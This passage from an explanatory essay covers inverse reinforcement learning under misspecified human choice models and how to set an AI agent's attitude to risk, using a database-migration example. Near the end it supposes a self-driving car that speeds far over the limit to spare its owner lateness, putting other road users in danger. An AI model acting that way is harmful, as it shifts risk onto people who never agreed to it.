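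The researchers generated 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions per state and two possible results per action. Leaving any of three states earned a reward, and each reward had four possible values, which made 64 candidate reward functions. A simulated person produced 3, 15 or 30 actions, and an observer used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate. The score was the log loss on the true reward function. An observer who ignored the actions and treated all candidates as equally likely would score log 64, or about 4.2.

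Observers who treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational could do worse than if they had ignored the data, because log loss penalises confident mistakes. If the probability they assign to the true reward falls from 1/64 to 1/1,000, the loss rises from 4.2 to 6.9. In one grid, a person who could look only four steps ahead went to a nearby reward because she couldn't see the one further away. An observer using the Boltzmann model would conclude that the distant reward was not much better.

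A rough model of the bias was often enough to prevent this. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann choice. An observer who knew the person was short-sighted but assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness also did much better.

When observers knew the bias exactly, biased people could reveal more about their reward than rational ones. With 30 actions, every bias except the prospect-style one made inference better than it was from rational behaviour at at least one strength. Strong optimism was the most informative. Behaviour reveals a reward only if it changes with the reward, and some biases make it change more. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, a planner that looked seven steps ahead drove much the same way under all of them, so the observer learned almost nothing. With a planner that looked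 three steps ahead, the observer's log loss fell from 1.39 to 0.69, which is like raising the probability of the true reward from 25% to 50%.

The researchers chose the best strength for each bias after seeing the results, so the comparison favours the biases. The finding shows that a bias can help an observer who models it correctly, but not that people's actual biases help.

We can learn little from the prospect-style exception about whether probability weighting makes choices less informative, because that bias changes the rewards but not the probabilities. Taking logarithms makes a reward of 4 count only 2.3 times as much as a reward of 1, so people with different rewards may act more alike. The second most informative setting did distort probabilities, since the illusion-of-control rule with n = 0.1 turns a one-in-ten risk into about 44%.

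### When a better model guarantees a better reward

Improving a model of how people choose doesn't always improve the reward inferred from it, as adversarial examples by Hong and colleagues show. In one example, people choose a number between 0 and 1, and somebody whose reward favours numbers near 0 wildly overvalues a tiny region around 1. If the designer's only observation falls in that region, the inferred reward favours numbers near 1. This can happen even when the region is so narrow that the true and assumed choice probabilities hardly differ overall.

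Their more hopeful result is a bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{KL}\left(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot \mid s)\right)\right]$$

The left side is the expected squared error in the reward parameters. On the right, D_KL measures how far people's true choice probabilities π\* diverge from the assumed ones, averaged over the situations people encounter. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of a choice curves as the reward parameters change. The bound requires that a single reward fits the data best and that c is positive, which is called strong log-concavity.

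Both requirements are demanding for rare disasters. If no question involves losing the records, every value for that loss fits equally well. Even if some questions do, c is zero for all the others, because their answers don't depend on how bad the loss is. Hong and colleagues state the condition for every choice, but their proof needs only enough curvature in the data as a whole. Under the Boltzmann model, a question with probability p of losing the records contributes

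$$\beta^2 p^2 P(1-P)$$

where P is the share of people who choose the risky plan. The risk enters as a square, so rare disasters contribute very little.

Suppose β = 1 and the designer is certain that lost records are worth between −60 and 0. If the fast plan has a one-in-ten risk of losing the records, the model predicts that 73% of people choose it, but 70% actually do. The bound limits the error in the value of lost records to 3.3, and the actual error is 1.5. If the risk is one in a thousand, the same divergence between true and assumed choices allows an error of more than 500. The bound is then useless, because the designer already knows the value to within 60. It is also useless at a one-in-ten risk if the designer can't say how bad the loss could be, because the curvature is close to zero when nearly everyone refuses the plan.

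Averaging over questions makes the problem worse. If one question in a hundred involves data loss, the average curvature for that outcome is a hundredth of its value on that question, while errors in modelling the other 99 questions still count in full. The bound also doesn't cover parameters whose increase makes a choice first less likely and then more likely, as happened with risk aversion under logit noise.

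Hong and colleagues prove another upper bound on the divergence, for people with false beliefs about the odds. The bound is correct but very loose. It is 800 with two actions, rewards no larger than 1, γ = 0.99 and beliefs that are wrong by one percentage point. For comparison, the divergence between 70% and 73% in the example above is about 0.002.

Their experiments are more encouraging than these limits. In three grids and a spacecraft-landing game, small simulated biases led to small reward errors. The researchers also modelled ten real players, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards the players' behaviour, the error in the inferred reward fell. But the unknown reward was always a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, and the assumed model moved straight towards the correct one. Improvements to a model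 of how people judge disasters may not be as smooth.

### Mistakes that the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which departures from a model would do no harm with unlimited demonstrations. Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and their stronger standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

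| Assumed model | Same best policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Only if the model is exactly right | Not guaranteed even then |
| Boltzmann choice | If people take the best actions most often and every action sometimes | If only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | If only the weight on randomness is wrong |

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the weight on randomness may even vary with the true reward.

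For the migration, the Boltzmann condition means that the designer learns the right plan for those odds if people inflate the risk slightly and 60% still choose the fast plan, but learns the wrong one if they inflate the risk so much that only 30% choose it.

Skalse and Abate can tolerate a wrong β because they leave the whole reward function unknown, so a wrong β only rescales it. The earlier finding that a wrong β changes the inferred value of lost records applies when the designer has already fixed the values of the other outcomes. The whole error then falls on the value of lost records.

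All three models need correct transition probabilities and a correct discount factor. If a fast migration is worth 1,010 when it succeeds and −9,020 when it loses records, its expected return at a 10% risk of loss is 7, the same as with the original values of 10 and −20. At an 11% risk, its expected return is −93. Demonstrations at a single level of risk can't rule out such extreme rewards, so a small error in the assumed odds can greatly change the expected return.

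In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that small errors in the odds or the discount factor would lead to similar policies. Their 2024 paper shows that this is not guaranteed. However small the error, the STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards can be arbitrarily close to 0.5 or larger for some reward functions. Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring numerical distance between rewards, for assuming that a single reward fits best, and for leaving unclear how often strong log-concavity holds.

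These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, and knowing some of the rewards rules out many of those functions. If the designer knows that success is worth 10, mistaking a 10% risk for 11% changes the inferred value of lost records only from −20 to about −17. But when an event is rare, a small absolute error in its probability can be a large relative error. Mistaking a risk of 0.1% for 0.2% changes the inferred value from −20 to −5. A wrong discount factor can also distort the inferred value greatly when a disaster comes late. If people discount a loss 100 steps away at 0.99 per step and the designer assumes 0.98, the loss will look about 2.8 times as bad as it is.

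Another of their theorems shows that when the observed choices contain small errors, no model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a small STARC distance. For example, if 51% of people prefer plan A to plan B but the designer's sample shows 49%, the inferred reward ranks the two plans in the wrong order and the distance is 1. The agent loses very little by choosing the worse of two nearly equal plans, but the STARC distance doesn't reflect this because it rescales all rewards to the same size. The theorem is therefore less worrying for the agent's behaviour than for the inferred reward.

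The table covers only the three standard models, but the results on wrong odds, wrong discount factors and small errors in the observed choices apply to a much wider class of models. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) lists prospect theory among the extensions still to be studied.

### Options that people never considered

A designer can model people's noise and risk attitude correctly and still be wrong about which options they were choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of someone buying peanuts. The shop sells an expensive packet with flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer one with more peanuts. She notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher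 prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of error in four grids containing lava. The median regret was zero for every type of error they tested, so the robot often behaved just as well as it would have without the error. Average regret was much higher, at 2.06, when the best option was missing from the person's real set and the real set and the robot's assumed set each contained options that the other lacked. In one case it reached 24.7. In the worst situation, the person picks the better of two bad routes, but the robot assumes that all her other options were better than the one she took. It therefore learns the opposite of what she wants, for example that she prefers long routes through lava.

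They suggest assuming a larger set of options when in doubt. This was usually the safer error in their simulations, where people always chose the best option they had, but it can also lead an agent to take too much risk. Suppose half of the engineers who demonstrate a migration don't know the slow method exists, and 73% of the others choose the fast one. About 87% of all demonstrations will then use the fast method. A designer who assumes everyone knew both methods will value lost records at −11 instead of −20, and the agent will accept a 19% risk of losing them when the true limit is 13%.

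### Six tests to run in order

The designer should start with the repeated questions, because they measure noise without assuming anything about how people value plans. If people have the same chance P of giving their preferred answer each time, they will repeat an answer with probability a = P² + (1 − P)², so

$$P = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

If people repeat 82% of their answers, P is 90%, and no model can predict more than about 90% of individual answers. The Boltzmann model fails this test if people are no more consistent on easy questions than on hard ones, which points to a constant error rate. If people are less consistent about gambles than about guaranteed outcomes with the same difference in value, a single β is wrong. If each person is consistent but people disagree with one another, the assumption that they share a reward function or risk attitude is wrong.

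The designer can next offer choices in which one plan dominates the other, such as two fast migrations that are identical except that one has a 3% risk of losing the records and the other a 5% risk. With expected return and β = 1, the Boltzmann model predicts that 35% of people choose the riskier one. If almost nobody does, people's errors don't depend only on the difference in value, and a β fitted to these questions will be too high for harder comparisons. If many people choose a plan that is much worse in every respect, they may be answering at random or misreading the display. The valuation rule is unlikely to be the cause, because expected return, expected utility with an increasing curve, cumulative prospect theory and CVaR never value a dominated plan above the plan that dominates it.

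This is also the time to ask people what else they could have done, to check which options they considered. If somebody chooses an option that the model treats as unavailable, the assumed set of options is wrong. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot fall back on a safe default policy when this happens.

The third test is to hold out whole ranges of probability. The designer should fit the model to risks between 2% and 20%, say, and predict the answers for risks below 1% and above 40%. A random split is a weaker test because, for each held-out answer about a 5% risk, the fitting data contain many answers to nearly identical questions. If the model fails, its errors will run in one direction, such as predicting too few risky choices at every high risk. If this happens even though people answer repeated questions as consistently in the held-out ranges as elsewhere, the valuation rule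 probably mishandles probabilities. But the designer should first check that people understood and believed the stated odds.

Fourth, the designer should fit competing valuation rules to the same answers, using the same noise model for each. It helps to estimate the value of lost records separately at each level of risk. Suppose people value lost records at −20 but follow Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 probability weights. A designer who assumes expected return will then get about −71 from questions with a 3% risk, −41 at 10% and −17 at 50%. The outcome is the same each time, so the change in its estimated value is evidence against expected return. If the best valuation rule changes when the designer switches to another noise model, the designer can't separate noise from risk attitude with these answers. If every rule fails, people may be using a reference point or judging each plan against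 the other plan on offer.

The designer can also simulate answers from each rival choice rule with a known reward and fit the other rules to those answers, much as Chan and colleagues did with biased planners. This shows how wrong the inferred reward would be if the chosen rule were false. If a false rule predicts the simulated answers well but recovers the wrong reward, the designer can't detect the mistake with those questions and needs different ones.

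Fifth, the designer should compare the best actions under each of the remaining rewards at the odds the agent is likely to face. The table shows this comparison for the two explanations of the 30% share, with the agent maximising expected return in both cases.

| Choice | Best plan if lost records are worth −20 | Best plan if they are worth −38.5 | Regret from wrongly using −20 | Regret from wrongly using −38.5 |
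|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% risk, or a certain 6 | Fast | Fast | 0 | 0 |
| 10% risk, or a certain 6 | Fast | Slow | 0.85 | 1 |
| 50% risk, or a certain −8 | Fast | Certain loss | 6.25 | 3 |

At a 1% risk, the designer doesn't need to know which explanation is right. In the other two rows, the test fails because models that fit the original answers equally well lead to different recommendations. This casts doubt on the assumption that the answers identify the reward well enough to choose a plan, so the designer should ask more questions at the odds where the recommendations differ.

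Finally, the designer should report how much the rewards and recommended actions vary across all the models that passed the earlier tests, not just the uncertainty within one model. With 1,000 answers to the original question, the expected-return model puts the value of lost records between about −40 and −37 with 95% confidence, and −20 is far outside that interval. If the models differ from one another by much more than the width of their intervals, the result depends mainly on which choice model is used, and the designer should report the reward as unresolved at any odds where the models recommend different plans.

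## Using the fitted model to set an AI agent's attitude to risk

A fitted model of how people choose isn't enough to determine how an AI agent should choose. However well it fits, it can't show whether people who treat a 10% risk as if it were 16% would want an agent to do the same.

### Four policies and two accounts of the same answers

There are at least four ways to turn the fitted model into a rule for choosing plans. A copying agent values plans exactly as the model predicts people do, including their probability weighting. A maximising agent keeps only the inferred reward and picks the plan with the highest expected return. A limiting agent also uses the inferred reward, but applies a risk measure or limit that the designer has chosen. An asking agent consults the user when rival models lead to different choices.

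The table applies these policies to the database example, using the two accounts that explain why 30% of people chose the fast migration. One is expected return with lost records valued at −38.5, and the other is probability weighting with lost records valued at −20. The limiting agent rejects any plan with more than a 5% chance of losing the records. The asking agent compares what a maximising agent would do under each account.

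| Policy | Account of the 30% | 1% risk, or a certain 6 | 10% risk, or a certain 6 | 50% risk, or a certain −8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Expected return | Fast | Slow | Certain −8 |
| Copying | Probability weighting | Fast | Slow | Fast |
| Maximising | Expected return | Fast | Slow | Certain −8 |
| Maximising | Probability weighting | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Limiting | Either | Fast | Slow | Certain −8 |
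| Asking | Both | Fast | Ask | Ask |

When the slow plan guarantees a 6, every policy recommends the fast plan up to a 5% risk, whichever account is right. Just above 5%, the limiting agent switches to the slow plan. Under the weighting account, a copying agent switches at about 7% and a maximising agent at about 13%. Under the expected-return account, both switch at about 8% because there is no weighting to remove.

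Copying can also make an agent less cautious. People who follow the 1992 weights treat a 50% risk as if it were 45%. If the alternative were a certain loss of 4 instead of 8, a copying agent would value the fast plan at −3.6 and take it. A maximising agent would accept the certain loss, because the plan's expected return is −5.

The limiting agent makes the same choices under both accounts because its limit ignores how bad the loss is. This is also its weakness, since it would accept a certain loss of 100 to avoid a 6% chance of losing the records, an outcome worth −20. A risk measure can take severity into account, but some measures miss rare losses. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) suggests that the most cautious agents could judge a plan by the 5% quantile of its outcomes, the level that outcomes fall below only 5% of the time. If the fast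 plan has a 4% risk of losing the records, this quantile is 10, the value of success, however bad the loss is. CVaR with α = 0.05 is the safer choice for rare disasters because it averages the worst 5% of cases, which gives the same plan a value of −14.

The designer must also avoid counting people's caution twice. Suppose the weighting account is correct, but the designer values lost records at −38.5 and adds CVaR with α = 0.5 to be safe. At a 5% risk, the agent values the fast plan at 5.15 and chooses the slow one. The people it learned from value the fast plan at a little under 7 and would choose it. If the designer values lost records at −20 and keeps the same CVaR, the agent values the fast plan at 7 and chooses it too.

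An agent that asks the user should ask about outcomes that involve no probabilities, because someone who inflates a 10% risk will probably do so again if the agent repeats the original question. It could ask whether the user would rather lose the records for certain or accept a guaranteed outcome worth −30. At β = 1, almost everyone who values the loss at −20 would choose to lose the records, and almost nobody who values it at −38.5 would. The agent can learn from the answer how bad the loss is for the user, but the user still has to say whether the agent should weight the probability of the loss as they do.

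### Whether probability weighting is a mistake

The main reason to remove the weighting is that it changes with how people learn the odds, as the description-experience gap shows. An agent that copies the weighting could therefore refuse a migration if it was fitted to written odds but accept it if it was fitted to repeated recordings, even though the odds and the value of the records are the same. The user probably doesn't want the decision to
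 depend on that difference.

People may also reject their own weighting when they see it. Someone who has read that the risk is 10% might be surprised to learn that they acted as if it were 16%. The evidence for this is thin, however, because although some people changed their minds in the Slovic and Tversky study, it was about the Allais paradox, not a single small risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that it can be hard to tell an attitude to risk from a simple error in reasoning about probabilities.

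Another argument is that an agent that is cautious about each choice can do worse overall when it makes the same choice many times. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that many people would refuse one coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750, but more would accept a hundred tosses. The average gain is $125 a toss, and the chance of losing money overall drops from 50% with one toss to 7% with a hundred. If lost records are worth −20, an agent that uses the fast plan for 100 migrations has an 88% chance of achieving a higher total value than it would with the slow plan, and for 1,000 migrations the chance is above 99.9%.

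The calculation assumes that failures are independent. If a single bug in the agent can ruin every migration, a thousand migrations could all fail together. Averaging also doesn't help a customer who needs only one migration.

### Risk aversion as a reasonable preference

Removing all the weighting would go too far if some of it reflects an attitude people would defend. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person can give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. As Clatterbuck and colleagues explain her view, two people can want the same things equally and agree on the odds, yet differ in how much they will risk to get them. One of them might think it is better to secure something moderately good than to have only a chance of something very good.

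Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, ranks a plan's outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. It starts with the worst outcome, which the person is sure to do at least as well as, and adds each possible improvement:

$$REU = u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(P_i)\,\left[u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})\right]$$

Here Pᵢ is the chance of getting at least xᵢ, and r is the person's risk function. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², every chance of an improvement counts for less than its stated probability. A coin toss that wins 200 or loses 100 has an expected value of 50, but its risk-weighted value is −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −25. The fast migration is worth −20 + 0.9² × 30 = 4.3, so a person with this risk function chooses the slow plan.

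This attitude can explain choices that expected utility can't. In the Allais paradox, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Squaring the chances allows both preferences if $5 million is worth between about 1.2 and 3 times as much to the person as $1 million.

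The risk function is mathematically similar to the weighting in cumulative prospect theory, because both transform cumulative probabilities. They can still lead to different plans. With r(p) = p^1.67, Buchak's theory explains the 30% share with lost records valued at −20, as probability weighting does. But it gives a 50% risk of losing the records a weight of 69%, whereas the 1992 function gives it 45%. Buchak's theory therefore values the fast plan at −10.6 and recommends the certain loss of 8, while a copying agent with the 1992 weights takes the fast plan.

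The designer can test which kind of caution people have by asking about both high and low risks, and by presenting them both as written odds and through repeated samples. If people give extra weight to bad outcomes in all these cases, and still do so after seeing how much expected return they give up, the agent should treat this as a preference. Weighting that appears in only one format should not affect the agent's decisions.

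### Representatives and tools

Whether an agent should share its user's attitude to risk also depends on its job. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish proxy agents, which act as the user's representative, from off-the-shelf tools, which people use to get a good result. An assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in someone's name represents them badly if it is much bolder or more timid than they are. A tool can have a different attitude to risk as long as it gets its user what they want.

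They illustrate the difference with a cautious investor whose adviser gambles her retirement savings and wins. If she is cautious only as a strategy for getting money, she has lost nothing. If she also cares about not putting her savings at risk, the adviser has wronged her even though she made money. The first view supports treating AI agents as tools, while the second supports treating them as proxies that defer to their users.

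Even a proxy may need limits on the risks it takes. Some users might want a financial agent that puts everything into lottery tickets, and Clatterbuck and colleagues ask whether it would be responsible to offer one. For agents that are tools rather than proxies, they suggest following retirement plans, which offer a menu of portfolios. One example from the broker Charles Schwab compares hypothetical portfolios between 1970 and 2014. The conservative one returned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14%, and the aggressive one returned 10% with a maximum loss of 44.4%. A developer could describe migration agents similarly by publishing how long each version takes and how often it loses records.

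Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer tools partly because they doubt that developers can measure an individual's attitude to risk precisely. In experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people avoided risk more when the payoffs were real than when they were hypothetical. Raising the real stakes made people avoid risk even more, but raising the hypothetical stakes made little difference. An agent fitted to answers about hypothetical disasters may therefore take more risk than its user would in a real one.

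As an alternative, Clatterbuck and colleagues propose asking people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, then sorting them into five classes. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, answers to this question were a fairly reliable guide to people's overall willingness to take risks, and a single underlying trait explained about 60% of the variation between areas such as driving, health and money. A score like this could help a user pick an agent from a menu. It can't replace comparisons between plans, because it doesn't measure how bad losing the records would be. Clatterbuck and colleagues have not tested the scheme and call for more research on it.

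They also suggest that after a bad outcome, an agent could contact its user, explain that the outcome had, say, a 20% chance of happening, and ask whether to keep making such decisions. This is more informative than asking the user to rate the outcome. But if the agent asks only after losses, users will always answer with a loss fresh in their minds, so it should also ask after some successes that carried the same risk.

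The timing of a question matters too. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn developers against using last-second approvals to avoid liability, because approval means little unless the user has the time and information to refuse. They discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Its safety driver had completed the route more than 70 times, and the car alerted her 0.2 seconds before impact. A migration agent should ask before it starts moving the records, while the slow plan is still available.

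### What people have said about delegating risk

A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that asks people how much risk an AI agent may take on their behalf, although one may exist. The questionnaire in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asks how much of a task people would hand to an AI agent, and how far they would trust it compared with a human worker or a mixed team. These questions measure people's willingness to delegate, not the chance of failure they would accept. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) studies an AI agent that speaks for patients in planning their future medical care, and raises the question of whether such an agent should be conservative, assertive or neutral.

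The closest experiment, reported by Ellis and Huang (2026) in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well an AI agent can predict its user's choices. The study analysed 267 adults in the United States who chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an agent. One agent received a person's choices and another received their instructions, and both predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs. The agent with the choices was right 74% of the time, and the agent with the instructions 71%. An agent needed only two of a person's choices to match the accuracy of the agent with the instructions.

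People whose choices showed more Allais-type patterns were harder to predict, especially from their instructions. This suggests that telling an agent to be careful is a poor way to convey an unusual attitude to risk. Participants also had to choose one of the two agents to act for them, and they picked the more accurate one no more often than chance. If developers offer a menu of agents, users will need to see each agent's track record to choose well.

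Ellis and Huang score an agent by whether it matches what the person chose, so an agent that corrected the person's probability weighting would score worse, even if the person later approved of the correction. Participants also earned only $12 on average, so the results don't show how much risk of a serious loss they would let an agent take.

### Preferences as evidence of something else

All four policies start from people's preferences, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue are the wrong target. People construct their preferences from their values and reasons, often as they choose, and these preferences vary with context and change over time. A choice between two migration plans is therefore evidence of what someone values, such as reliability or speed, but an agent shouldn't treat the choice as its goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited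 to their role, which the people affected would negotiate.

For a general assistant, the standard is what a good assistant would do. A good assistant doesn't claim to be certain about its user's preferences, and it helps the user make an informed choice when two options are hard to compare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that RLHF already works partly this way, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it. A standard for migration agents might require a tested backup before any fast migration, even if nobody mentioned backups when comparing the plans.

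The best reply is that applying a standard still requires numbers. A duty to take reasonable care doesn't settle whether an agent may accept a 3% risk of losing records to avoid finishing late, and it is sensible to ask people about that trade-off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that a single reward function can suit a narrow task in which people are willing to trade one value against another, and they describe aligning with people's better-informed preferences as a partial solution.

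A designer can rely on an inferred reward for a task as narrow as a database migration. The designer can use comparisons to estimate how bad each outcome is, while the agent's role determines which precautions are compulsory and when the agent must ask. The case is much weaker for an assistant that helps someone for years with their health, money and career, because the trade-offs they accept in one area may not apply in another.

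### Risks to people who were never asked

The records in a company's database may belong to its customers. If the company's managers answered the questions, the value of −20 reflects the harm to the company, and perhaps some concern for the customers. But nobody asked the customers, so no test of the managers' choice model could reveal how much the loss would harm them. Suppose the harm to customers is a further 100 on the same scale. The fast plan's expected return is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−120) = −3, and the slow plan is clearly better.

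Adding the customers' loss to the reward corrects this decision, but it allows a gain for the company to offset a risk to somebody else. If a successful fast migration were worth 25 to the company, the fast plan would again have the higher total, although the customers would face the same danger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that an assistant promote its user's interests only within limits that protect other people. No affected person should be able to reasonably reject these limits, and they note that a fair agreement might include compensation.

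Buchak proposes that when nobody knows the affected people's attitudes to risk, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, a carpool driver discovers that the seatbelts in the back are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but can repair the seatbelts and arrive late without asking, even if it turns out that the passengers would all have preferred to take the risk.

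Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the rule treats exposing people to losses as worse than depriving them of gains, which already assumes strong risk aversion. An overcautious financial adviser also costs a client money. This objection is stronger when one person bears both the risk and the benefit than when the benefit goes to someone else. Customers who wouldn't benefit from a faster migration lose nothing if the agent is careful. If they would benefit, for example because the service is down until the migration finishes, the designer should ask a sample of them how much risk they would accept.

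An agent can also endanger others while respecting its user's caution. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that drives 30 miles per hour over the speed limit because its owner is risk-averse about being late. Other road users bear the danger. A limiting agent needs a separate limit for each kind of harm to other people, and the user should not be able to relax those limits.

Limits on single decisions don't control what happens when many users rely on the same agent. If 1,000 companies each accept a 1% risk and the failures are independent, about 10 will lose their records. If the risk comes from one shared bug, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 will lose their records on the same day and a 99% chance that none will. Each company faces the same odds in both cases, so its answers about its own migration can't show how much worse the shared failure would be for everyone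 else.
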